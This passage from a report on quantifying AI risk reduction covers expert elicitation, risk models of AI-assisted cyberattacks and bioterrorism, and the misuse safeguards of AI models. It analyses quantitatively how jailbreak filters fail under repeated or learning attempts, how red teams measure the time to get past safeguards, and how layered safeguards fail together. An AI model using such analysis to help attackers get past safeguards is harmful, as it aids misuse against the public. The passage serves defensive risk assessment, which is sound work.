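The relative reduction is 68 per cent. The 89 per cent figure measures how far the safeguards would offset the new capability, and it assumes, probably wrongly, that they would leave the original 0.3 per cent unchanged. One of the safeguards was a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders, which could also stop a terrorist who had never used a chatbot. If screening reduced the 0.3 per cent to 0.2, AI would account for 0.2 points of the remaining 0.4 per cent, and the safeguards would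 have removed 79 per cent of the AI-added risk. The 0.3 per cent is also a forecast for the real 2028, so it already includes whatever help from AI the experts expected.

The 0.4 per cent forecast is also for a package of measures. On the AI side, the scenario required the most capable models to be proprietary, with their weights kept private, and companies to have safeguards against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). On the DNA side, it required all major economies to mandate screening. The 0.85-point reduction can't be attributed to any one of these measures. If either half of the package would achieve most of the reduction alone, adding the other would help little. Adopting only one half would be a waste of money if each is useless without the other. A company considering anti-jailbreaking work needs one forecast for screening alone and another for screening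 combined with anti-jailbreaking safeguards.

The scenario was also more favourable than a real policy is likely to be. A law can't make weights private again once people have downloaded them, and an attacker might order DNA from a country without a screening law. Experts may have allowed for imperfect enforcement, or they may have pictured the safeguards working as intended. Anyone applying the 68 per cent to an actual bill would have to adjust it for how much the bill covers and how well the safeguards work in practice, but this could count some problems twice, since some experts may already have allowed for them.

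The spread of the experts' answers also matters. Parry and colleagues asked a very similar question about 2028 (it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage), and the median was again 0.3 per cent. But a quarter of their forecasters gave 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more. Two people who gave 0.005 per cent and 1 per cent could agree that a measure removes 68 per cent of the risk, but their estimates of the absolute reduction would differ by a factor of 200.

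### Two probabilities or one ratio

This is a reason to ask for the relative reduction directly. Egan and colleagues did so for threats to the supply chains of computer hardware, such as theft, hurricanes and blocked transport. They defined a countermeasure's effectiveness, E, by the equation

reduced risk = (1 − E) × R₀

where R₀ is the probability of the event, times the chance that it does harm if it occurs, times the size of the harm. An expert didn't have to say which of the three would fall. A watchdog may catch a thief or scare him off, and people who disagree about which is more common can still agree that the dog halves the losses. Each expert moved five dots on a screen to sketch a distribution for E, starting with a "50-50 value", which people found more comfortable than naming the most probable one. They could assess seven to twelve pairs of threats and countermeasures in 15 to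 20 minutes.

Asking experts only for E, the percentage of the risk that the measure would remove, is quick and doesn't require them to estimate a baseline risk they may know nothing about. But E runs only from 0 to 100 per cent, so an expert who thinks the measure would backfire cannot say so. A single percentage also doesn't show the circumstances in which the measure works. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent, and that the measure would remove 20 per cent of the risk in the first case and 80 per cent in the second. She might report an average effectiveness of 50 per cent. Multiplied by her average baseline of 5.5 per cent, this gives a reduction of 2.75 percentage points. The correct figure is the average of 2 points and 0.8 points, which is 1.4 points. The first calculation overstates the effect by a factor of about two because the measure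 removes a larger share of the risk when the risk is low.

Asking for R₀ and R₁ separately avoids both problems but brings others. An expert who rounds to the nearest tenth of a per cent can't report that a measure cuts a risk of 0.1 per cent by a third. The second answer may also stay too close to the first, or move because the expert infers from a question about a safeguard that the number should go down. In the biorisk study, an expert who had just given 0.3 per cent as the ordinary risk might have treated it as the natural figure to return to once the safeguards were in place. An organiser can test for this by first asking half the panel about the world with the measure.

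The same experts should estimate both R₀ and R₁. Asking one group about R₀ and another about R₁ would prevent one answer from influencing the other, but when opinions are as widely spread as in Parry and colleagues' survey, the difference between two small groups would mostly reflect who happened to be in each. A sensible compromise is to collect both probabilities from each expert, show her the ratio they imply, and ask whether she believes it. If she gave 1 per cent and 0.9 per cent but thinks the measure would halve the risk, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

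### Very small probabilities and contradictory answers

Most people have little feeling for the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 per cent, though the first is ten times the second, just as 50 per cent is ten times 5. Frequencies help because "1 in 10,000" and "1 in 100,000" at least look different. Odds help in the same way, and for small probabilities they are nearly identical to frequencies (a probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 999 to 1 against). A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the probability by ten, gives small probabilities as much room as large ones, but it may also lead people to mark a wider range than they intend.

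Comparison events give experts something familiar to hold a tiny probability against. Righetti's instructions included a list of them, with rough estimates:

| Event | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| A pandemic the size of swine flu (100,000 deaths) in a given year | 1 in 20 |
| A pandemic the size of COVID-19 in a given year | 1 in 100 |
| A random American is a Harvard student | 1 in 15,000 |
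| A random American is a neurosurgeon | 1 in 60,000 |
| Lightning strikes a given person in a given year | 1 in 1,000,000 |

An expert about to write "0.01 per cent" for an engineered epidemic can ask herself whether she thinks it is 500 times less likely than a pandemic the size of swine flu from any cause. Such comparisons can also anchor people's estimates, so a list of them should cover a wide range of probabilities rather than cluster around the organiser's own guess.

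Coherence checks test whether an expert's answers can all be true. The probability of an epidemic with at least a million deaths can't exceed the probability of one with at least 100,000. A steady risk of 0.3 per cent a year must add up to about 1.5 per cent over five years. An expert's risk estimate shouldn't rise when a second safeguard is added, unless the expert can explain how the safeguard would raise the risk. Righetti alerted participants to clear errors and inconsistencies and let them decide whether to change their answers.

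A less obvious check applies whenever the questions include a scenario. An expert's overall forecast has to be a weighted average of her forecasts with and without that scenario:

overall risk = p × (risk if the scenario happens) + (1 − p) × (risk if it doesn't)

In the biorisk study, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent overall and at 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Someone who held both views could give that capability a probability of at most 20 per cent, because 0.2 × 1.5 per cent already accounts for the full 0.3 per cent. Most participants expected the capability to arrive after 2030, so their figures may have been consistent at the time. An existing model turned out to have passed the test within months of the survey, so for an expert who stands by the conditional answer, the relevant baseline is now 1.5 per cent instead of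 0.3 per cent.

### Combining the answers

The median expert on R₀ and the median expert on R₁ may be different people, so subtracting one median from the other can give a reduction that nobody expects. Three invented experts are enough to reproduce the headline figures of the biorisk study:

| | Risk without the safeguards | Risk with them | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
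| Ana | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 points | 20% |
| Ben | 1.25% | 0.2% | 1.05 points | 84% |
| Chloe | 5% | 4.8% | 0.2 points | 4% |
| Median of each column | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.2 points | 20% |

The difference between the two median risks is 0.85 points, or 68 per cent. Yet the median of the experts' individual reductions is 0.2 points, or 20 per cent in relative terms, and two of the three experts think the safeguards achieve very little. With other numbers, the difference between the medians could instead understate the median reduction. Nothing suggests that the real panel looked like this, but we can't rule it out from two medians alone. Means avoid this problem because the difference between the mean risks always equals the mean reduction. Here the mean risk falls from 2.25 to 1.8 per cent, so both are 0.45 points. An organiser should calculate each expert's own reduction before combining the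 answers, and should publish each expert's pair of answers.

Medians of different quantities can also change by different proportions. When Righetti's six experts considered the two new AI capabilities, their median risk of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent a year, but their median for expected deaths rose by only 40 per cent, from 5,000 to 7,000. They may have thought that less skilled attackers would cause smaller epidemics, or the two medians may have come from different experts.

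But one expert can dominate a mean. If five experts put a risk at 0.005, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 5 per cent, the median is 0.3 per cent and the mean is 1.3 per cent, and the last expert accounts for nearly four-fifths of the mean. The geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.24 per cent. A decision-maker who considers all five equally credible should use the ordinary mean to calculate expected harm, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 5 per cent matters a great deal. The median is less affected by an expert who misread the question or misplaced a decimal point. When the mean and median differ by a factor of four, as they do here, it is probably best to find out why the fifth expert's estimate is so high.

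Organisers can also weight the experts' answers. Egan and colleagues' software can weight everyone equally, weight people by how confident they say they are on a scale from 1 to 7, or give more weight to those with narrower ranges. The last two options favour experts who express more confidence, whether or not they know more. Murray and colleagues found that their cybersecurity experts varied a lot in how confident they were in assessing their own uncertainty. Roger Cooke's "classical model" instead weights experts by how they do on test questions whose answers the organiser already knows. This is fairer, but the test questions must resemble the real one, and good ones about the effect of AI safeguards would be hard to find, so equal weights are a reasonable default.

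A single average can hide a split between two camps of experts, however they are weighted. Egan and colleagues average the experts' curves instead of fitting one bell curve to all of them, so the two camps remain visible as two peaks. Such a split often means that the experts disagree about one crucial fact, and investigating that fact may take less effort than holding another round.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

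Forecasting tournaments motivate people by scoring their forecasts against what happens. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. Such scoring works poorly here because no outcome can show the difference between R₀ and R₁, and a single period reveals little about a rare harm. Suppose a forecaster forfeits $1,000 times the square of the gap between her probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the epidemic happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true risk is 0.4 per cent and she says 1.25 per cent, her mistake costs her 7 cents on average.

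Righetti paid each expert a flat $1,000 and each superforecaster a flat $400. A flat fee pays people for their time, so their motivation to answer carefully has to come from concern for their reputation or interest in the subject.

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser recruits two groups of skilled forecasters, keeps them apart, and pays each forecaster according to how close her estimate is to the other group's median. She knows that the other group is well informed and is working on the same problem under the same incentive, so her best guess at their answer should usually be her best guess at the truth. The organiser can pay the forecasters as soon as both groups have finished, so the method can be used for events decades away and for things that never happen.

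Ezra Karger, an economist who also worked on the biorisk study, tested the method with colleagues in 2021. On questions whose answers became known, people with this incentive forecast about as accurately as people paid for accuracy. The researchers then used the method to estimate how many deaths different COVID-19 policies would prevent, which is the same kind of question as how much an AI safety measure would reduce risk.

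The main objection is that the method rewards agreement. Suppose most forecasters believe a filter would cut misuse by 60 per cent, but one has seen unpublished tests that suggest 10 per cent. She earns the most by writing 60, so the panel loses the information it most needed. If both groups share a popular mistake, both will earn money for repeating it. Karger and colleagues found that the method gave accurate forecasts on answerable questions, which is reassuring, but common opinions may be better founded about ordinary world events than about catastrophes with no precedent.

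An organiser can reduce the damage by giving both groups the same evidence, including any private test results, before they answer. The organiser can also ask each person for her own estimate alongside her prediction of the other group's median, paying only for the prediction. If the two numbers are far apart, she probably knows or believes something that the others don't, and the organiser can ask her what it is.

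### Language models in place of experts

Good experts are scarce, and a model of even one type of attack may need dozens of estimates. Murray and colleagues therefore tried using language models as simulated experts. They built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, asked the panel of nine human experts about one of them, and had language models with different expert personas produce large numbers of estimates of AI's effect. One human expert checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

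The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, such as the chance that a step in an attack succeeds. The two groups agreed less about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, where the simulated experts often predicted a much smaller effect of AI. The humans also differed from each other far more on quantities than on probabilities. The simulated experts estimated a lower total risk than the humans, and the gap was larger for more advanced AI capabilities. The simulated experts were also more certain, especially about the most capable AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

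The low totals are a concern when estimating a safety measure's effect. If a simulated panel understates R₀ but gets the relative reduction right, it understates the absolute reduction by the same proportion, and it does so most for the advanced systems that the measure may be intended for. The simulated probabilities were encouragingly close to the human ones, but the humans may also be wrong. Murray and colleagues used models available in 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, so the comparison would need to be repeated for them.

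Giving one model twenty personas doesn't produce twenty independent opinions. The personas share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so a narrow range of answers among them is poor evidence of accuracy. Simulated experts are more clearly useful for preparing and supporting a human elicitation. They can test draft questions for ambiguity, collect arguments the panel might overlook, flag incoherent answers, and estimate minor quantities so that scarce human experts can focus on the most important ones.

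## Modelling the path to harm and where the measure acts

An expert who estimates the chance of a major cyberattack in a single judgement has to weigh in her head how many groups will try, how often they will succeed and how much damage a success will do. With a risk model, the estimator gives each of these quantities a number, calculates the harm, then changes only the numbers that the measure would affect and recalculates.

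The bioterrorism estimate that Righetti showed his panel came from such a model. He built it at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, and it has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the police or other defences would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
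- the number of deaths if it does

In Righetti's scenario, new AI capabilities let more people make a virus and lead more of them to try. The number of people who could carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent. Most of the newly capable people have less training, and Righetti assumes that such people are less likely to try.

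The model also shows how much a measure could reduce the risk at each point. Even a safeguard that completely stopped AI from helping attackers would only return the risk to 0.15 per cent, a reduction of 0.9 percentage points, or 86 per cent. Better epidemic control acts on a later parameter and has no such limit. Halving the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic would halve the risk with or without AI.

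### Trees and networks

Engineers often draw the path to harm as an event tree, which starts from one event and branches wherever something can succeed or fail. Suppose thieves make one serious attempt a year to steal a company's model weights. They have a 20 per cent chance of getting into the network, a 25 per cent chance of then reaching the weights, and a 40 per cent chance of then copying them before anyone notices. The annual risk of theft is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 2 per cent. Locks that halve the chance of reaching the weights would reduce the risk to 1 per cent. This assumes that the thieves don't change their methods. If some of them would bribe an employee instead, the tree needs another branch.

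A fault tree works backwards from the harm to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors.

Multiplying the average probabilities of each step gives the wrong answer when one hidden factor affects several steps. Suppose a thief must pass two barriers. Nine in ten intruders are amateurs, who pass each barrier 10 per cent of the time, and one in ten is a professional, who passes each 90 per cent of the time. On average, intruders pass each barrier 18 per cent of the time, and multiplying gives 3.2 per cent for both. The true figure is 9 per cent, and professionals account for nine-tenths of it. A lock that stopped only the amateurs would therefore prevent just 10 per cent of thefts, even though it stopped 90 per cent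 of intruders.

A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each item has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' states. In this example, arrows would run from the intruder's skill to each barrier.

### SaferAI's cyberattack models

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, built nine cyberattack models as Bayesian networks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the method in six steps. The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They then break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage per successful attack. They take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers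 do.

In the third step, they use threat reports and past cases to estimate every factor for attackers who use little or no AI. SaferAI calls the result the baseline risk, but it differs from R₀, which includes whatever help attackers will get from AI if nobody adopts the measure. The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its score on a standard test. In the fifth, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score.

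The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every factor from the range the experts consider plausible, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. A modeller can then report how likely each level of damage is, such as the chance that annual losses exceed $1 billion.

One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The attackers rank in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable state operations. Estimating this one scenario took human experts eight weeks and cost $10,000. The table follows the structure of such a model, with invented numbers.

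| Factor | Little or no AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chance of breaking into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then gaining an administrator's rights | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then spreading to other machines | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of then locking the files and getting paid | 80% | 80% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $54 million |

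Since criminals already have AI, the baseline for judging a new measure is the $54 million in expected damage. If an AI developer's filter denied AI's help to the groups behind half of that damage, leaving them where they would be without AI, expected damage would fall to $37 million. If small companies instead required a second login check that halved the chance of a break-in, it would fall to $27 million. Offline backups that cut the damage per attack by 40 per cent would reduce it to $32.4 million.

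When companies combine measures, they save less than the sum of what each measure saves alone. Login checks alone save $27 million and backups alone save $21.6 million, but together they save $37.8 million, because backups can't reduce the damage from attacks that the login checks have already stopped.

Murray and colleagues found that AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase. AI increased the number of attackers and attempts, the success rates and the damage, so a model that tracked only success rates would miss part of what a safeguard prevents. The hardest stage for attackers also changed with the AI available. In the ransomware model, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than spreading to other machines for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for those with the best AI of late 2025.

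### From a test result to a number in the model

A test score can't be entered directly into such a model, because no stage of an attack consists of passing a test. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to relate test scores to one stage, the creation and use of malicious software against a large company. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them.

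The researchers told experts that criminals had a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at this stage without AI. They showed the experts five exercises, which had taken the fastest teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, the experts estimated the chance of success if that exercise was the hardest the criminals' AI could solve. The estimates were 30 to 35 per cent for the models then available, and 40 to 65 per cent for a model that could solve the hardest exercises. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question. The estimates are therefore rough, but they are in a form that a risk model can use.

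The experts assumed that the criminals had full access to the AI's capabilities. A developer's safeguards act on that access, so the chance of getting it is a separate number. Suppose the AI would raise the chance of success from 25 to 50 per cent, and safeguards keep 60 per cent of criminals from getting its help. The overall chance is:

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25% = 35%

The safeguards keep out 60 per cent of criminals but lower the chance of success at this stage by only 30 per cent in relative terms, from 50 to 35 per cent, because criminals who are kept out can still succeed without AI. Multiplying the chance of access by the chance of success with AI leaves out those successes. It gives 20 per cent, which is lower than the criminals' chance of success with no AI at all.

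### Repeated attempts

The chance of access depends on how many attempts someone makes as well as on a filter's test score. Suppose a filter blocks 95 per cent of attempts to get a harmful answer. If someone makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that the filter blocks them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 per cent.

If every answer does a little damage, as with advertising spam, the right input is the 5 per cent of answers that get through. If a single answer is enough for serious harm, the right input is the 64 per cent chance that a person who makes 20 attempts succeeds at least once. The effect of an improvement also depends on the number of attempts. Raising the block rate from 95 to 99 per cent removes four-fifths of the answers that get through. This lowers the chance of at least one success from 64 to 18 per cent for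 a person who makes 20 attempts, but only from nearly 100 to 87 per cent for someone who makes 200. Limiting each person to three attempts would lower the chance to 14 per cent even if the block rate stayed at 95 per cent, provided that nobody could get round the limit.

Real attempts are seldom independent. All the filters in this table would block 95 per cent of first attempts.

| How the filter fails | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
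|---|---|
| It lets through 5% of everyone's attempts, independently | 64% |
| It blocks 99% of attempts by nine people in ten, but only 59% by the tenth | 26% |
| It never stops one person in 20, and always stops everyone else | 5% |
| Each person's chance starts at 5% and rises by one point after every failure | 96% |

If only some people can exploit the filter's weakness, repeated attempts help the others little, but they help a great deal if people learn from their failures. A developer can't distinguish these cases by giving each tester one attempt, so the developer needs testers who keep trying and a record of how long they take.

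### From testers' hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert such a record into expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is for an imaginary AI assistant that could help people with little expertise cause large-scale harm.

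The developer hires a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards, and gives them a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. The results form a curve that relates the time each tester spends to the number of requests the assistant answers. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead adds to their times the delay each ban would have caused, which it estimates in a separate test.

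Experts supply the other inputs: the number of attempts per year (a), the damage per success (D), how long people are willing to spend, and how the chance of success grows with time. Expected annual harm is then

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) describes how attempts are distributed by the time t that people spend on them, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends that long. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. Safeguards slow people down, which lowers p(t). If a project takes two months with an unprotected assistant and the safeguards add four months, someone who spends six months now has only the chance that two months used to give.

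The following numbers are invented. They are based on ten attempts a year, $1 billion of damage per success, and safeguards that triple the time any project takes.

| Time the person spends | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with an unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60% | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 6 months | 30% | 1.5% | 9% | 3% |
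| 12 months | 10% | 2.5% | 15% | 6% |
| Average over all attempts | | 1.0% | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Expected annual harm | | $100 million | $600 million | $210 million |

Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm with no assistant from the harm with a safeguarded one, because the developer in their example wants to show that releasing the assistant adds little risk. The difference is $110 million a year. The effect of the safeguards is the harm with an unprotected assistant minus the harm with the safeguarded one, which is $390 million. A developer could accurately report either figure, so readers need to know which comparison it made.

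Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that developers can make them all cautious, for instance by hiring testers who are more skilled than the likely attackers. Cautious assumptions help to show that the risk is below a limit, but they are less suitable for estimating ΔR because they overstate R₁ and so make the safeguards look less effective than they are. A government that compared this cautious estimate with a best guess for another measure might choose the wrong measure.

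The model also treats attempts as independent, but one person who finds a way past the safeguards could publish it and make every other attempt easier. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit because each attempt takes a long time. A developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within a month would stay below the limit, so the speed of the response is part of the measure. A developer can't count on this delay for harms that someone could cause within days using a few answers.

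### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and running a separate filter on its answers. Suppose each of two safeguards fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 per cent of the time. But two safeguards trained on the same examples may have the same blind spots. If a fifth of each one's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both, that cause accounts for 2 per cent, and each fails for reasons of its own 8 per cent of the time. The chance that both fail is about

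0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264

or 2.6 per cent. Engineers call this common-cause failure. An estimator who ignored it would understate the remaining risk by a factor of more than two and a half.

The shared weakness also affects which measure to add next. A third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the chance that all of them fail from 2.6 to about 2.1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if all three failed independently. Halving the likelihood of the shared cause would lower it from 2.6 to 1.6 per cent without a new safeguard.

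Testing each safeguard separately can't reveal that their failures are correlated, since each would show a 10 per cent failure rate. The developer has to measure what share of the attempts that get past one safeguard also get past the other. That share would be 10 per cent if the failures were independent, but here it is 26 per cent.

Shared causes also affect attackers' successes. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the chances of success at both stages rise together. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. Estimating the connections between parameters is laborious, because a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs to consider and one with ten parameters has 45.

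### Delaying dangerous capabilities

Some measures affect risk by changing an intermediate quantity, such as the date when a danger arrives. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers create AIs above a given level of capability. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is an example. A model of its effect needs to estimate how the delay changes the date and how that change affects the risk.

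Lifland's median estimate for the first link is only two to three days because it assumes that Anthropic pauses pretraining but continues the rest of its research and development. Lifland expects a larger effect if Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model in its own research, and keeps doing so while AI takes over AI research. This would postpone AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by a median of about four weeks. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock find that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The two results are consistent, but they come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right.

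The effect of the delay also depends on what the developer would have done without it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the pause and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. A commenter there asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would change the date by less than a comparison with uninterrupted pretraining suggests.

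Estimating how much a delay would reduce risk requires a view of what people would do with the extra time. If another year of preparation would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and every day counted equally, two and a half days would lower it by about 0.03 points. But the days may not count equally. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. If nobody used the time, a delay would only postpone the harm. Any forecast with a fixed end date would still show a lower risk, because some of the harm would fall after that date.

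The six weeks of security and alignment work need separate branches, as does the chance that a less careful rival catches up. Suppose better security lowers the chance that the weights are stolen from 2 to 1.5 per cent, and one theft in ten leads to a catastrophe. This would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, more than the later date does in the same example.

### The dispute over splitting a problem into steps

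Each extra step adds another estimate that could be wrong. If an estimator overstates each of five factors by 50%, the product is too high by a factor of 7.6. Errors in different directions partly cancel. If the errors in five factors are independent and each is typically a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five, compared with 32 if all the errors pointed the same way.

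These errors affect the absolute reduction more than the relative one. If login checks halve the chance of a break-in and change nothing else, they halve the harm on that path, however wrong the other numbers are.

Leaving out whole paths has the opposite effect. Suppose the modelled paths contain 60 per cent of the risk, and a measure halves the risk on them without affecting the rest. The model shows a relative reduction of 50 per cent when the true figure is 30 per cent, but it gets the absolute reduction right. The absolute figure is also wrong if the measure pushes attackers onto a path the model omits. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts in which participants suggested that many current models in effect produce lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some scenarios. Some participants also doubted whether more detail helps when data are poor, since it can give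 a false sense of accuracy.

Experts may agree about each step in a model and still disagree about the total, because they think the model omits something important. If AI makes ransomware more profitable, more criminals may take it up, and companies that lose money may spend more on defence. SaferAI's models hold defences fixed and treat the factors as independent, so they capture neither response. An expert who estimates annual damage directly can allow for both.

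But experts who answer only the broad question may have different attacks in mind without knowing it, and their answers don't show where a safeguard would act. It seems best to ask for both the total and the steps. If the model implies $54 million of damage and the experts expect $200 million, the organiser should find out what the model is missing before using it to evaluate a filter.

Nuclear safety offers some encouragement that modelling the path to harm can be useful. The 1975 reactor study showed that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that regulators had focused on. The study drew heavy criticism, and in 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for some of the findings. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island involved both a small leak and human error. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails and have records for many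 of its parts, but people modelling AI risk have less to work from.

The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues discuss two partial substitutes. One is to vary each uncertain input and see whether the conclusion changes. This identifies the inputs that matter most, but a model can still be wrong even if its conclusion stays the same. The other is to test individual steps, for example with a randomised trial of how much an AI model helps novices with a hacking task. Such a trial can correct one estimate in the model, but it can't identify paths to harm that the model leaves out.

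Jackson and colleagues also note that models can give different estimates of total damage and still rank the same measure first. A ranking is easier to support than an amount, and for some choices it is enough. In the ransomware example, login checks beat backups regardless of the number of attacks, because they remove 50 per cent of the damage and backups remove 40. The filter's rank depends on how much AI helps the attackers. The filter prevents more damage than backups only if AI multiplies the damage by more than five, compared with 2.7 in the table. Someone choosing between the filter and backups should therefore spend the research budget on that multiplier before refining the other numbers.

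## What security controls achieved in practice

Modeling the path to harm requires figures for how well safeguards work in ordinary use. Security controls can provide some of these figures because real attackers have been trying to defeat them for years. The most data is available for login checks. By one estimate, attackers broke into about seven million Microsoft business accounts in five months of 2022.

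### Multifactor authentication

Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires something besides a password, such as a code on the user's phone. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) compared Microsoft business accounts with and without it. Specialists had reviewed a set of accounts that showed suspicious activity. The researchers counted the break-ins among these and used random samples of all accounts to scale the counts up. They estimate that attackers broke into 1.0071 per cent of the accounts without MFA and 0.0079 per cent of those with it, an absolute reduction of about one percentage point and a relative one of 99.2 per cent.

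Each organisation's administrators decide who must use MFA, so it was not assigned at random, and administrators who require it may be more careful in other ways too. The method can also miss break-ins that never look suspicious. Attackers can get round MFA by hijacking a session after login, as *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) points out, and such thefts may be harder to spot. All six researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the product.

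A smaller analysis avoids some of these problems by looking at 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had obtained the password and tried to use it. MFA stopped 98.6 per cent of these attacks. Without MFA, the password would presumably have worked nearly every time, so it matters less how careful the administrators were. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66 per cent of the time, and Microsoft's app failed about 1 per cent of the time.

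Meyer and colleagues also report that 99.17 per cent of compromised accounts lacked MFA. Such a figure means little without the share of all accounts that have MFA. If only 1 per cent of accounts had MFA and it did nothing, 99 per cent of compromised accounts would still lack it.

Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* reports a much lower figure, a 50 per cent decrease in compromised accounts when the company switched on a second login step for more than 150 million people. Users didn't have to volunteer, which removes one source of bias. The comparison is still unclear, because 9to5Google describes it as one with people not enrolled, who may have differed in other ways. They may also have had some protection already, since Google challenges suspicious logins on ordinary accounts. If so, the 50 per cent measures what the second step adds to existing safeguards, which is closer to what R₀ −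 R₁ requires.

How well a control works also depends on the attacker's skill. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study in which extra login checks stopped every automated attack and 96 per cent of bulk phishing (deceptive emails sent to many people), but only 76 per cent of attacks aimed at a particular person.

### From accounts to companies

Companies usually want to know whether a control will prevent a costly incident, and the evidence on that is weaker. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies, seven academic and eleven from industry, that relate security controls to outcomes at real organisations. In one, the insurance broker Marsh asked companies about eleven controls and compared the insurance claims of companies with and without each one. The last column of the table converts Marsh's ratios into relative reductions, on the generous assumption that the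 control caused the whole difference.

| Control | How many times less likely a claim was | Implied relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (closing off services and settings that attackers could use) | 5.58 | 82% |
| Tight control of administrator accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of individual computers | 2.23 | 55% |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
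| MFA | 1.44 | 31% |

MFA came last of the eleven, although it stops nearly every attack on a single account. Gaps in coverage could explain much of this. At Microsoft's rates, and assuming that break-ins are independent, a company with 1,000 accounts and no MFA would almost certainly have at least one break-in over the five months. If the company puts MFA on 900 accounts, the expected number of break-ins falls by 89 per cent, but the chance of at least one falls by only a third, to 66 per cent. Covering the last 100 accounts lowers that chance to 8 per cent. So if a single break-in is enough for disaster, most of the benefit comes from covering the last tenth of the accounts.

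The review suggests other explanations. Marsh's clients may be larger companies that attract more skilled attackers, and Marsh tested each control separately, without allowing for other differences between the companies.

Those differences can make a useless control look effective. Suppose half of all companies are careful and have a 2 per cent risk of a breach, and half are careless and have a 10 per cent risk. If 80 per cent of the careful companies and 20 per cent of the careless ones buy a control that does nothing, the buyers' average risk is 3.6 per cent and everyone else's is 8.4 per cent. The control then appears to cut the risk by 57 per cent, slightly more than Marsh's figure for monitoring.

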